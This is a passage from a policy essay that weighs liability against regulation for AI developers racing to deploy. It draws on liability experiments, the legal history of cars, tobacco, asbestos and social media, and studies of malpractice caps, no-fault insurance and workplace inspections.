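Other experiments have tested liability on people who had no rival. One of the first, *An Experimental Study of Single-Actor Accidents* (Kornhauser and Schotter, 1990), compared strict liability with negligence. Economic theory predicts that people will take the same care under both rules if the court sets the right standard, but in the experiment negligence with the right standard worked better. An accident cost the player who caused it money but hurt nobody else, so the experiment could not show whether people would take care for a victim's sake.

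*Relative Performance of Liability Rules* (Angelova, Armantier and colleagues, 2013) added real victims. Students in Germany did sums to earn the right to take part, and each potential injurer had 40 units of money. In each of five rounds, the potential injurer could pay 1 unit to cut the chance of an accident from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. An accident cost another student everything they had, either 30 or 50 units.

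| Rule | Share who should pay for safety, in theory | Average share who did |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | 0% | 50% |
| Strict liability | 100% | 66% |
| Negligence | 100% | 70% |

Strict liability and negligence both increased care, but by 16 to 20 percentage points rather than the 100 that theory predicts, and the difference between the two rules was not statistically significant. Many students paid to protect a stranger even when they would not have been liable for the harm, and many did not pay when doing so would have saved them money on average. They made these decisions before learning whether they would be the injurer or the victim, which may have made them more considerate than a company would be.

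Angelova and colleagues also found that students took about as much care when the victim stood to lose 50 units, more than an injurer could pay. Theory predicts this result, so it doesn't contradict the argument that judgment-proof companies are careless. A strictly liable student always had at least 35 units left to lose, so spending 1 unit to cut the chance of an accident by four percentage points saved at least 1.4 units in expected damages. Taking care would stop being worthwhile only for a student with less than 25 units. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how a start-up would behave if it could cause a hundred times more harm than it could pay for.

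Who receives the money may also matter. Baumann, Friehe and Langenbach (2020), in *Fines versus Damages*, gave each injurer 750 points and let them spend up to 240 on preventing an accident that would cost another person 300 points. After an accident, one group of injurers paid 270 points to the victim, a second paid the same amount as a fine that went to a charity, and a third paid nothing.

Injurers spent an average of 125 points on care when they would owe damages, 99 when they would owe a fine, and 49 when they would owe nothing. Damages led to about 25 per cent more care than an equally large fine, possibly because people felt more responsible for a victim they would have to compensate. Participants also rated damages much more morally appropriate than fines.

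Spending 60 points on care would have minimised the combined cost of precautions and accidents. Injurers who owed nothing spent less than that, and those facing damages spent about twice the optimal amount. If companies reacted the same way, replacing damages with fines of the same size would reduce care, though some of the lost care might not have been worth its cost.

This experiment compares two ways of making injurers pay for harm. It does not compare liability with direct regulation, because injurers paid the fine only after an accident and had no safety rule to break.

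Liability may also change behaviour by showing people what others expect of them. In *Laws and Norms*, Deffains, Espinosa and Fluet (2019) let participants choose actions that benefited themselves but could cost strangers money. They compared strict liability, negligence and no liability, and varied how strongly the law was enforced. People gave more weight to strangers' losses when there was a liability rule, even when enforcement was too weak to make harmful choices unprofitable. There was some evidence that strict liability had a stronger effect than negligence.

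This matters because in Shavell's model of joint use, liability achieves nothing if it is too weak to make any firm exceed the regulatory standard. If the people running AI companies respond as these participants did, even lawsuits that rarely succeed could encourage some care. But the participants were spending their own money and had no competitor. A manager who answers to investors and fears losing customers may care less about strangers, and none of these experiments tested whether the effect persists in a race.

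None of the experiments put liability and regulation into the same race. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest testing liability in future work, and their game would be a reasonable place to start. In one group, a winner who chose Unsafe could sometimes injure a third participant and owe that person fixed damages. In another, a rule could limit the number of Unsafe choices, with inspections that caught only some violations. Another group could face both. Varying the size of the prize in every group would show whether damages and the rule become less effective as players have more to gain from winning.

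## Legal history: whether courts respond to new technology sooner than statutes

Anyone hurt by a new technology can sue at once, but a new lawsuit does not establish what other companies must do. To compare the speed of liability and regulation, we need to date several steps in each, starting with the first harm. For liability, the later steps are the first suit, the first win for a victim, agreement among most courts on the rule, and a change in what companies do. For regulation, they are the proposal, the statute, the agency's rule and its enforcement.

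The table gives some of these dates for four technologies in the United States.

| Technology | First suits against makers | First important win for a victim | First US rule aimed at the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | By 1912 | 1916 | 1901: Connecticut speed limit |
| Cigarettes | 1954 | 1988 (lost on appeal in 1990) | 1965: warning labels |
| Asbestos insulation | 1966 | 1973 | 1971: limit on workplace dust |
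| Addictive design in social media | 2022 | 2026 (appeal pending) | 2022: California children's design law (court injunction in 2023) |

For all the technologies except cars, people sued before any such rule existed. But in every row, a legislature or agency acted before a victim won an important case. The early rules were mostly weak, and some of the largest changes in company behaviour came through the courts.

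### Cars

Connecticut's speed limit restrained drivers but did not address badly made cars. People hurt by defective cars had little hope of suing the maker, because American courts largely followed an 1842 English rule that only direct buyers could sue. Donald MacPherson had bought his Buick from a dealer, and he was hurt when a wheel with defective wooden spokes collapsed. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), New York's highest court held that Buick still owed him a duty of care, because a car with a bad wheel would foreseeably injure whoever used it. The ruling came 17 years after a taxi killed Henry Bliss, who is usually counted as the first American to die after being hit by a car.

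Other courts took longer to accept the *MacPherson* rule. In 1915 a federal appeals court, also sitting in New York, rejected a similar claim against Cadillac over a broken wheel, and it reversed its position only in 1919. The highest court in Massachusetts did not accept the rule until 1946, so car makers faced different law in different states for 30 years.

In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), a case about a power tool, California's highest court made manufacturers strictly liable for defective products. Judges still disagreed about whether car makers had to protect people in crashes that the car did not cause. A federal appeals court in Chicago ruled in 1966 that they did not. Congress passed a car safety act that September, and the first federal standards for new passenger cars took effect in January 1968. Two months later, another federal appeals court ruled that car makers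 did have to consider crashes, and the Chicago court adopted that view in 1977. On this question, Congress and a new agency produced a national rule before the courts agreed on one.

### Cigarettes and asbestos

Studies published in 1950 linked smoking to lung cancer, and smokers began suing four years later. No jury awarded damages until 1988, when one in New Jersey gave $400,000 to the widower of Rose Cipollone. An appeals court overturned the award. Congress had required warning labels by 1966. In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), the US Supreme Court held that the federal labelling law preempted, or displaced, state law and so barred some claims that companies had failed to warn smokers after 1969.

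In 1998, tobacco companies settled with 46 states for about $206 billion over 25 years and accepted limits on advertising. Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration authority over cigarettes only in 2009. Litigation therefore did more than Congress, and 11 years sooner, but the settlement still came 48 years after studies linked smoking to lung cancer.

Asbestos is a harder case for liability because the disease can take decades to appear. In 1924 a British medical journal described a textile worker's death from asbestos dust, and in 1931 Britain introduced dust controls for asbestos factories. Clarence Borel began installing insulation in the United States in 1936. He fell ill in the 1960s, sued in 1969 and died before the trial. A federal appeals court upheld the judgment for his family in 1973, ruling that the manufacturers should have warned workers of the danger.

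By then the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, had issued an emergency limit on asbestos dust. It did so in December 1971, less than eight months after it opened. That was still 35 years too late for Borel, and Britain's 1931 rules would not have covered most insulation workers. Courts would also respond late if an AI system caused a harm that nobody noticed for years.

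### When courts lead, and in which direction

*The T.J. Hooper* (1932) is the best-known example of a court demanding more than an industry's usual practice. In March 1928, two coal barges sank in a storm off New Jersey. The tugs towing them, including the T.J. Hooper, had no working radios, so their captains missed the weather reports that had persuaded other captains to seek shelter. The tugs' owner argued that tug companies did not generally supply radios. Judge Learned Hand replied that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device, and his court held the owner liable.

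This rule matters for racing because, if courts applied it firmly, AI developers could not lower the standard of care by all skipping the same safety test. But a radio was cheap, and the court had good evidence that it would have helped. It would be harder to show that a new kind of AI safety test would have prevented an accident. The court also may not have been far ahead of practice, since the trial judge had found that most of these tugs already had radios, many of which belonged to the crew.

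A quick response from the courts may also protect an industry. In 1837 Nicholas Farwell, a Massachusetts train driver, lost a hand after another employee left a switch in the wrong position. In 1842, only seven years after the railway fully opened, the state's highest court held that his employer did not have to pay for injuries caused by a fellow worker's carelessness. Massachusetts replaced the rule with a workers' compensation statute in 1911. Gifford (2018) argues in *Technological Triggers to Tort Revolutions* that such reversals are part of a pattern in which industrial machinery led courts to replace strict liability with negligence, and later changes in technology led legislatures to enact compensation schemes.

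Graham (2012), in *Of Frightened Horses and Autonomous Vehicles*, examined how courts first applied tort law to cars, aeroplanes, radio and television, and Tasers. The first cases may differ from later ones, yet the rules judges make in them can last surprisingly long. Early car cases often involved horses that bolted at the sight or sound of an engine, which taught judges little about high-speed crashes. Graham also observes that courts tend to draw analogies to older technologies based on superficial similarities, and that these analogies become less suitable over time. Courts may also have trouble separating a new product's unreasonable risks from its perceived benefits, and its first users may find it harder to identify and win claims.

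On this account, an early ruling is not always an advantage. If the first important AI case concerned bad advice from a chatbot, a court might treat AI as a kind of publishing, and that precedent would fit poorly in a later case about a cyberattack.

### Social media

The social media cases are the strongest recent example of courts moving before Congress, but they also show how a statute can limit liability. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. Courts read this protection broadly, so for years people who sued a platform over a suicide or an eating disorder had little chance of winning.

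Their lawyers got around this by suing over the design of the apps. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court let parents sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed, after their sons died in a car travelling at over 100 miles an hour. Eight months later, the family of an 11-year-old girl who had killed herself sued Meta and Snap, claiming that their platforms were unreasonably dangerous, according to the Social Media Victims Law Center's *Meta Platforms, Inc. and Snap, Inc. Face Wrongful Death Lawsuit* (2022). By February 2023, 135 cases had joined the federal litigation, and that April the companies asked the judge to dismiss it, according to the center's *Lawsuit Updates & History*. The companies argued that product liability law did not cover apps because apps are intangible. The question was whether a platform is more like a newspaper or a machine, which is the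 kind of dispute about analogies that Graham describes.

The judge let many of the claims continue. In November 2025, a California state judge handling similar cases again rejected the companies' Section 230 defence and sent three of the cases to trial, according to Law360's case page, *In re: Social Media Adolescent Addiction*. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million. Her case concerned features such as infinite scroll and beauty filters, not what other users had posted (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Big Court Defeat Has Huge Implications for Lawsuits*).

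In June the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. According to Mondaq (2026), the judge found substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed the plaintiff regardless of the content on it. Meta had relied on a 2024 Supreme Court decision that protects platforms' choices about content as free speech, but the judge held that the decision did not cover harm from design. Both companies have appealed. Mondaq describes the law as unsettled until higher courts decide these questions. It predicts that Section 230 will be a weaker defence for AI companies because a language model writes its own output.

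On 26 August, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion over ten years to settle with nearly every US state and territory. It also agreed to a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, a block on use between midnight and 6 a.m., and an independent auditor with broad access to company information. Only a parent can remove the time limits. According to the National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation* (2026), these terms will change Meta's products more than the payment will.

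The settlement is a less clear success for liability than it appears, because government lawyers brought the case and relied partly on statutes. They accused Meta of breaking state consumer protection laws and a federal law on children's online privacy. The settlement's time limits and audit also resemble direct regulation, except that they bind only one company.

However, the settlement puts some pressure on Meta's rivals. Meta (2026) told investors that the states would receive about $12.7 billion regardless, but that another $5.3 billion depended on YouTube and TikTok. Both would have to introduce a one-hour daily limit, a night mode and age checks. Each would also have to match the $5.3 billion to release its half of that money. The states therefore have a financial reason to press Meta's rivals to accept similar limits, and Meta pays more if they succeed. This arrangement is an attempt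 to turn a settlement into a common rule for the industry, and it is too early to know whether it will work.

Settlements can change a company's conduct quickly, but they leave other courts without a rule to follow. Only one of the Los Angeles test cases has reached a verdict, and thousands of other cases are still pending. The Straits Times' *Meta, Snap head to trial in another case about social media's harms* (2026) reports that the plaintiff in the next test case settled with three companies and dropped the claims against Meta. Two more plaintiffs then settled with every defendant, and their lawyers expect the next test trials in March 2027, according to Cybernews' *Snap settles teen harm lawsuit over Snapchat's addictive features*.

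American courts moved faster than Congress on children's online safety, but not faster than every legislature. California passed its children's design law eight months after the 11-year-old's family sued, though a federal judge blocked it the following year, finding that it probably violated the right to free speech. Senators introduced the Kids Online Safety Act in February 2022, and the Senate passed it 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House let it lapse. Australia's parliament took about a week in November 2024 to ban children under 16 from holding social media accounts, and the ban took effect in December 2025, before the Los Angeles trial began. Mondaq's *Meta's $18 Billion Settlement* (2026) lists Brazil, Spain, the UK, Malaysia, Canada and France among the countries that have since moved to restrict children's access.

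Companies may also change their products before a court or legislature forces them to. Instagram introduced more restrictive accounts for teenagers in September 2024, while it faced the lawsuits and the Senate's bill. We can't tell from the date alone which pressure mattered, and bad publicity may have mattered as much as either.

### How long agencies take to write a rule

GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by Congress's auditors, timed the 58 significant standards that OSHA issued between 1981 and 2010. They took from 15 months to 19 years, averaging 93 months. On average, 39 of those months came after OSHA published a proposal. OSHA began the slowest, a standard for scaffolds on building sites, in 1977 and completed it in 1996.

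Officials and outside experts told GAO that the main causes of delay in OSHA's rulemaking were extra procedures, shifting priorities and strict court review. OSHA has to show that employers in each affected industry can comply and can afford to. Its staff visit workplaces to find out, but usually only where the employer agrees. Getting approval for an industry survey takes at least a year. Congress can also cancel a finished rule, as it did with a standard for repetitive strain and similar injuries that OSHA had spent more than eight years on.

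Congress can also speed an agency up. Nine of the 58 standards had deadlines from Congress or a court, and these took 55 months on average. The other 49 averaged about 100 months, based on GAO's figures. Some of the nine also had exemptions from normal procedures, so the deadlines may not explain the whole difference.

OSHA is slow even for a federal agency. EHS Today's *GAO Chief* reports that it takes about 50 per cent longer than the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set a standard. That would put the EPA's average at a little over five years.

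Agencies do not always meet deadlines set by statute. In 2002 a father backing up a car killed his two-year-old son, Cameron Gulbransen, whom he could not see. In February 2008 Congress passed an act named after the boy that gave the Department of Transportation three years to set a rule on rear visibility, but the department took six. The rule, which in practice requires a camera, did not apply to all new cars until May 2018. Many manufacturers had already been adding cameras because customers liked them.

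The next table compares these delays with the social media cases, starting from the first public step in each process.

| Process | Months |
|---|---|
| Average OSHA standard, first public step to final rule | 93 |
| OSHA standards with a deadline from Congress or a court | 55 |
| Rear-visibility act to final rule | 73 |
| Rear-visibility act to full compliance | 122 |
| January 2022 social media suit to first verdict | 50 |
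| January 2022 social media suit to Meta's settlement with the states | 55 |

The courts seem to have acted faster than OSHA typically issues a rule, and about as fast as it does under a deadline. But an OSHA rule covers every employer in the industries it names, while the verdict applied to two companies and could still be overturned on appeal. Four to five years is also long enough for AI developers to release several generations of models.

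Governments can act much faster after a disaster. In the autumn of 1937, a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 Americans. By the following June, Congress had passed an act requiring manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. In March 2019, the Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after the second of two fatal crashes. No court could have ruled on Boeing's liability that quickly. The agency could act because it already had the power to ground aircraft, which suggests that a legislature worried about speed should give a regulator emergency powers in advance.

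Those powers help only if agencies can use them. OSHA can issue emergency standards, but GAO reported in 2012 that OSHA had not done so since 1983 because it found the required evidence too hard to assemble. OSHA next used the power in 2021, during the Covid-19 pandemic.

### Keeping a rule up to date

A fast first rule is of limited use if it soon goes out of date. The act that created OSHA required it to adopt existing industry standards within two years and let it skip the usual procedures, so the new agency had a large body of rules almost at once. According to GAO, most of those rules had not changed by 2012, despite decades of progress in equipment and machinery. The Clean Air Act, by contrast, requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review certain standards regularly, and EPA officials said this helped.

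In *The Evolution of Common Law* (2007), Gennaioli and Shleifer model whether court decisions improve over time when judges have their own political views and cannot simply discard a precedent. Judges can distinguish a precedent, which means ruling that some new fact makes the present case different. One court might hold a developer liable for skipping a test, and a later court might excuse another developer because its model could do nothing dangerous. Judges may use such distinctions to favour the side they prefer. But each distinction makes the law take account of another relevant fact, and opposing biases tend to cancel out, so the law improves on average.

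Ponzetto and Fernandez (2008), in *Case Law versus Statute Law*, study judges who disagree but give some weight to precedent. Over many cases, the rule becomes more efficient and easier to predict. A statute does not improve like this, so they conclude that case law is the better system when the efficient rule stays the same over time. That condition counts somewhat against the claim that courts are best at keeping up with new technology, since new technology can change which rule is efficient.

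As a simplified example with invented figures, suppose courts require four weeks of safety testing when twelve would be right, and each leading case closes a quarter of the remaining gap. The standard rises to 6 weeks after the first case, 7.5 after the second and about 9.5 after the fourth, and it keeps getting closer to twelve with each further case.

Now suppose that AI systems become harder to test, so the right amount of testing rises by a week every year, and that a leading case comes every two years. In the long run, the courts' standard stays too short, by six weeks just after each case and eight weeks just before the next.

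A legislature that set the right figure and revised it every six years would do better than the courts, because it would never be more than six weeks behind. If it never revised the figure, it would do worse than the courts after eight years. The comparison depends mostly on how often courts and legislatures update their rules and how much they are willing to change them each time. Neither model includes an estimate of how many years this takes, so they don't show which is faster for AI.

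Strict liability partly avoids the problem of keeping a standard of care up to date, because it doesn't use one. However, US courts often still have to decide whether a product was defective.

### The bias in famous cases

Lawyers remember *MacPherson* and *The T.J. Hooper* because the courts did something new. They are less likely to remember suits that failed, and a settlement may leave no public record. A history built from landmark cases will therefore make courts look more adaptable than they are. Slow regulation can also attract attention. Congress asked GAO to study OSHA when people were already questioning how long OSHA took to regulate, so GAO's figures may make regulators in general look slower than they are.

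The technologies in these comparisons also did a great deal of damage, or people believed they did. A fairer study would start with every technology introduced in a given period, including those that proved harmless, and record when courts and regulators first dealt with each.

Such a sample would have to include dangers that regulators stopped early, which produce few lawsuits. In 1960 a manufacturer applied to sell the sedative thalidomide in the United States. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, repeatedly asked for better evidence that it was safe. While the company was still trying to satisfy her, doctors in Europe and Australia discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. It injured thousands of babies abroad but only a small number in the United States, where it had reached patients mainly through the company's own trials.

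## Natural experiments: whether liability and regulation made other industries safer

The Food and Drug Administration's caution over thalidomide protected many American children, but a single case can't show how much laws usually improve safety. Economists therefore look for natural experiments, in which a law changes for some people or firms but not for others.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a state limits the damages injured patients can recover, and surgical accidents there rise from 50 to 53 per 10,000 operations. In states that kept their old law, they rise from 50 to 51. The limit then seems to have caused 2 of the 3 additional accidents per 10,000. That conclusion holds only if accidents would otherwise have risen equally in that state and the others. It would be wrong if the state passed the limit because its hospitals were already getting worse.

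Most of the evidence on liability comes from medical malpractice, because US states have often changed their malpractice laws and hospitals keep detailed records of what happens to patients.

### Smaller damages for injured patients

Tort reforms are laws that limit lawsuits or damages. The most studied reform is a cap on noneconomic damages, which compensate people for pain and suffering rather than for medical bills or lost income. These damages make up more than half of a typical malpractice award, so a cap can greatly reduce what a doctor's insurer has to pay. If fear of damages makes doctors careful, harm to patients should increase after a state adopts a cap.

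In *First Do No Harm*, Currie and MacLeod (2008) used records of millions of American births between 1989 and 2001 to compare states that changed their liability laws with states that didn't. They found more complications during labour in states that capped damages, but fewer complications and fewer caesarean sections in states that limited joint and several liability. That rule lets a victim of several careless defendants collect the whole award from any one of them.

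Both results fit the idea that doctors take more care when they expect to pay for their own errors, even though both reforms reduce what some defendants owe. When a doctor and a hospital are both liable, the patient will often collect from the hospital, which has more money. If each has to pay only its own share, the doctor pays more of the cost of a mistake.

The reforms had less effect on high-risk births, according to Healthcare Economist's *Tort Reform and Birth Outcomes* (2008). That makes sense if the law worked by changing doctors' decisions, because doctors have less choice about how to handle such births. Neither reform had a clear effect on Apgar scores, a quick measure of a newborn's health. The main weakness of this evidence is that states did not adopt reforms at random, and something else in their hospitals could have changed at the same time. Yang, Studdert and Subramanian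 (2012), in *Does Tort Law Improve the Health of Newborns, or Miscarry*, studied about 2.4 million births and found no link between birth outcomes and either tort reforms or the price of malpractice insurance.

Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, studied a wider range of hospital accidents. They compared five states that adopted caps between 2003 and 2005 with states that did not, and counted accidents that good care can usually prevent, such as a punctured lung or a wound that reopens after surgery. In a 2018 draft, they estimated that caps raised the share of patients with at least one such accident by 0.16 percentage points, or about one extra patient in 600. One kind of injury to mothers in childbirth became 7 per cent more common. Deaths did not clearly increase.

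Only five states adopted caps, so an unrelated change in one or two of them could account for much of this result. Mello, Frakes, Blumenkranz and colleagues (2020), in *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality*, point out another possible bias. Doctors who fear lawsuits may admit patients who aren't very ill. If a cap makes them stop, the remaining patients are sicker on average and will have more accidents even if care stays the same.

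*Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality* (Frakes and Jena, 2016) found no evidence that care got worse after states capped malpractice damages. It used hospital records from 1977 to 2005, a period that includes the many caps adopted in the 1980s. It measured hospital stays that better care would have prevented, injuries to mothers during childbirth, and deaths from conditions such as heart attacks. The estimated effects of caps were close to zero and fairly precise, so a large effect on these outcomes is unlikely.

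A smaller effect on rarer accidents would be easier to miss. If 100 patients in 100,000 suffer a particular accident, chance alone will often move the count by 10 in either direction, enough to hide a 10 per cent increase. The UCLA Center for Health Policy Research (2022) recommends combining patients and outcomes for this reason. Zabinski and Black pooled many kinds of accident, which may be why they found an effect when others did not.

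### What the medical studies add up to

Mello and colleagues reviewed 37 studies of whether greater liability was associated with better care. Some studies appear in more than one row of the table.

| Outcome | Studies | No evidence that liability helped | Some evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childbirth | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Deaths outside childbirth | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Readmissions and avoidable hospital stays | 7 | 7 | 0 |
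| Other measures, such as surgical complications | 12 | 7 | 5 |

Even the favourable studies often had mixed results. One study of births ran 56 tests, of which two suggested that liability made births safer and one suggested that it made them more dangerous. If liability had no effect, about three of the 56 would still be statistically significant by chance at the usual threshold. Another study found that a doubling of a county's malpractice awards was associated with a 2 per cent fall in deaths from all causes. Mello and colleagues call this surprisingly large, because medical injuries cause only a small fraction of deaths.

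But counting studies also gives a weak study that could not have detected an effect as much weight as a strong one. Sage and Underhill (2020), in *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care*, an editorial on the review, raise a further problem. Of the 37 studies, 21 used a measure of liability that included the number of claims, the cost of claims or the price of insurance. Bad care leads to more claims, so places with more liability may have worse care, which could hide any benefit from deterrence.

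The review also counts Currie and MacLeod's result on the reform of joint and several liability as evidence against deterrence, because the reform limits what a defendant can owe. But if the reform made doctors pay more for their own mistakes, the result is evidence for deterrence.

*How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026), a more recent review of more than 100 findings, also finds that caps generally don't lead to worse results for patients. Its results on joint and several liability are closer to those of Currie and MacLeod. Of nine findings on births, six showed improvement after reform and none showed harm. The Kentucky Hospital Association, whose members face malpractice suits, paid for the review, which has not been peer reviewed.

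Courtemanche and Garuccio warn that most of these studies rely on a statistical method that economists now distrust. States adopted reforms in different years, and the method sometimes compares a state that has just adopted a cap with one that adopted a cap ten years earlier. If the effect of a cap grows over time, the state with the older cap is still changing, which makes it a poor comparison. Newer methods avoid this problem, but few researchers have applied them to malpractice.

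Caps also seem to attract doctors to a state. More doctors could mean shorter waits and better care, which might offset some of the harm from weaker deterrence. A study that finds no change in patients' health therefore can't rule out that individual doctors became less careful.

### A higher standard of care

Liability law covers both damages and what courts count as reasonable care, and changes to the standard of care seem to have mattered more.

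States once judged doctors by the customary practice of other doctors in the same area, so a doctor surrounded by poor care could meet the legal standard by giving poor care. Roughly 16 states switched to a national standard during the years Frakes and Jena studied. The switch raised the legal standard in states with poor care and arguably lowered it in states with good care. Frakes and Jena compare the switch to changing the speed limit, and a cap on damages to reducing the fine for speeding.

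The table shows changes in states that began with below-average care and then switched, relative to states that did not switch. The percentages are converted from the logarithmic estimates in Frakes and Jena's 2015 draft, which adjust for differences in patients, hospitals and incomes.

| Outcome | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Hospital deaths from selected serious conditions | −7% |
| Serious tears during childbirth | −27% |
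| Preventable complications of childbirth | −34% |
| Avoidable hospital stays | −37% |

Before 1982, the rate of serious tears in the worse-performing states with local standards averaged 68 per cent above the national rate. The draft's estimates imply that the switch closed about half of that gap.

The main threat to the inference is probably that states with unusually bad results tend to improve anyway. If that explained the improvement, states with unusually good results should have got worse, and Frakes and Jena found no evidence that they did. The estimates for deaths and tears also lose statistical significance if each state is allowed its own long-term trend. The published article is more cautious than the draft and says only that care may improve when the law sets a higher standard.

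Larger damages may do little if courts judge professionals by their profession's customary practice, because a doctor who follows custom isn't liable, however large the award might be. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, courts can hold AI developers to a higher standard than industry custom, and the medical evidence suggests that doing so could change developers' behaviour more than punitive damages would.

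Frakes and Jena's results also suggest that a low standard doesn't make careful people careless. That is mildly reassuring about weak rules for AI, but careful AI developers, unlike careful doctors, can lose customers to a careless competitor that finishes first.

### Why damages have so little effect on doctors

Mello and colleagues think the biggest problem may be that lawsuits are a poor guide to negligence. Most patients harmed by negligent care never make a claim, and many claims are weak. Doctors therefore tend to regard a lawsuit as bad luck. They also complain that they don't know what the law requires. Some errors are momentary lapses, which the threat of damages won't prevent.

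Insurance weakens the incentive further. Most doctors have enough malpractice insurance to cover any award, and insurers rarely raise doctors' premiums because of their individual records. Sage and Underhill add that many doctors don't know the law in their state or notice when it changes. Doctors who don't know about a cap are unlikely to become less careful because of it.

The US military provides a more extreme test than any cap on damages, because active-duty service members can't sue over malpractice by military doctors, although other patients can. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber found no more deaths, readmissions or preventable accidents among the patients who couldn't sue. Doctors did respond to the law, giving those patients fewer diagnostic tests and spending less on their hospital care, but they seem to have cut mainly care that patients didn't need.

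This was the only study in the review by Mello and colleagues that compared liability with no liability at all. But patients who can sue must sue the government, not the doctor, so a military doctor doesn't pay damages in either case. The study therefore shows more about how doctors respond to the prospect of a claim than about how a company would respond to having to pay damages.

These unnecessary tests resemble the developer's paperwork in the earlier example, which prevented no accidents but made a finding of negligence less likely. If AI developers reacted to liability as these doctors did, they might run more evaluations without making their models safer.

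The review and the editorial favour making hospitals, rather than individual doctors, the main defendants. Hospitals are sued more often, their premiums depend more on their own record, and they can change procedures that no single doctor controls. An AI company is more like a hospital in these respects, so doctors' weak response to liability probably understates how much it could affect an AI developer.

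### Drivers, accident victims and pilots

Drivers pay more directly for their mistakes than doctors do, because insurers usually charge more to drivers who cause crashes. Some US states weakened this incentive to drive carefully by introducing no-fault insurance. Under these schemes, each driver's own insurer pays for injuries, and victims can sue the other driver only if their injuries are serious enough.

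Cohen and Dehejia (2004), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, compared states that changed their laws between 1970 and 1998 with states that did not. They estimated that no-fault laws increased traffic deaths by about 6 per cent. Deaths also rose when laws requiring insurance led more people to buy it, presumably because insured drivers had less to lose from a crash.

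A 6 per cent increase is large, given that drivers already risk their own lives when they drive badly. It is also a little surprising, because the family of someone killed in a crash can usually still sue under no-fault. The effect would have to come from drivers who took less care to avoid smaller accidents and so had more fatal ones too. Many states adopted no-fault in the early 1970s, when fuel prices and speed limits were also changing, which may have affected some states more than others. David Loughran's 2001 study for RAND, a research institute, found no effect of no-fault on accidents. On balance, the driving evidence supports the view that liability deters carelessness, though less firmly than the 6 per cent figure alone would.

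Reducing liability can also make people safer. In *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths* (2007), Rubin and Shepherd compared non-traffic accidental deaths in states that did and did not adopt tort reforms between 1981 and 2000, and estimated that the reforms together led to about 24,000 fewer deaths. Caps on noneconomic damages were associated with fewer deaths, but deducting victims' insurance payouts from their awards was associated with more.

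Rubin and Shepherd suggest that lower liability costs made medicines, safety equipment and medical care cheaper, so people bought more. Potential victims may also have become more careful because they could expect less compensation. Both explanations are plausible, but they measured neither directly. Accidental deaths include many falls, drownings and poisonings for which nobody would have sued, so other differences between states could easily affect the total. Shepherd's later study found that two reforms were associated with more deaths, two with fewer, and two had no clear effect. Mello and colleagues list that study among the few in their review whose methods they don't fully endorse. The estimate of 24,000 lives is therefore a weak basis for policy.

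Aviation provides a cleaner test of whether people take more care when they expect less compensation. In 1994 Congress barred most lawsuits against manufacturers of small planes once a plane was 18 years old. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) compares planes on either side of this cut-off. Accidents became less likely after a plane passed it. Owners and pilots also behaved more cautiously, which fits the idea that they had relied partly on being able to sue.

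Ageing may also explain part of the result, but is unlikely to explain all of it. Planes may change hands or fly less as they get older, which would reduce accidents without anyone taking more care. These changes happen gradually, though, and the legal cut-off is sudden.

This study shows that product liability can make users careless. It doesn't show whether liability made manufacturers careful, because they had designed these planes at least 18 years earlier and could no longer change them. The law also preserved the right of people on the ground to sue. For AI, the result matters most when a business customer can check what a model does. For example, a hospital may check less if it expects the developer to pay for every mistake. The result matters less for people who can't take a comparable precaution, such as someone whose electricity fails after a cyberattack.

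### Injury insurance and inspections at work

Workers' compensation imposes something close to strict liability on employers. They pay for injuries at work whether or not they were careless, and workers give up most of their rights to sue. A large employer's insurance premium depends heavily on its own injury record, while a small employer pays close to its industry's average.

Moore and Viscusi (1990), in *Compensation Mechanisms for Job Risks*, compared the risk of death at work in states with more and less generous workers' compensation. Higher benefits make injuries more expensive for employers whose premiums reflect their injury record. They estimated that without workers' compensation, about a third more workers would die on the job, a far larger effect than most malpractice studies have found.

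The estimate is less secure than its size suggests. Every state had a scheme, so Moore and Viscusi had to use differences between states to project what would happen without one. States with generous benefits may also have had stronger unions or stricter inspectors. Moore and Viscusi were right to focus on deaths, though, because better benefits encourage workers to report minor injuries, so recorded injuries can rise even when workplaces become safer.

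The best evidence on direct regulation also comes from workplaces. California's safety agency randomly selected some employers in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these employers with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not selected. Inspected employers had 9.4 per cent fewer injuries and 26 per cent lower injury costs than the others. Inspections did not measurably reduce their sales, employment or chances of survival.

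Because the inspected firms were chosen at random, this comparison avoids the main weakness of the tort reform studies. But 409 pairs is not a large sample for measuring injuries, so some uncertainty remains. An inspected firm might also discourage its workers from reporting injuries. However, small injuries are easier to hide than serious ones, and the cost of injuries fell more than the number of injuries, so underreporting probably doesn't explain the result.

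All these employers already had to pay for injuries through workers' compensation, but inspections still made their workplaces safer. Either their premiums did not reflect the full cost of injuries, or managers had overlooked precautions that were worth taking. This supports Shavell's case for using both liability and regulation. We can't infer from it what regulation would achieve alone, or whether the rules themselves were worth having, because both groups of employers were under the same rules and differed only in inspections.

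### Rules that work and rules that don't

Inspections show the effect of enforcing a rule, but the effect of a new rule is easier to measure in places that only just fall under it.

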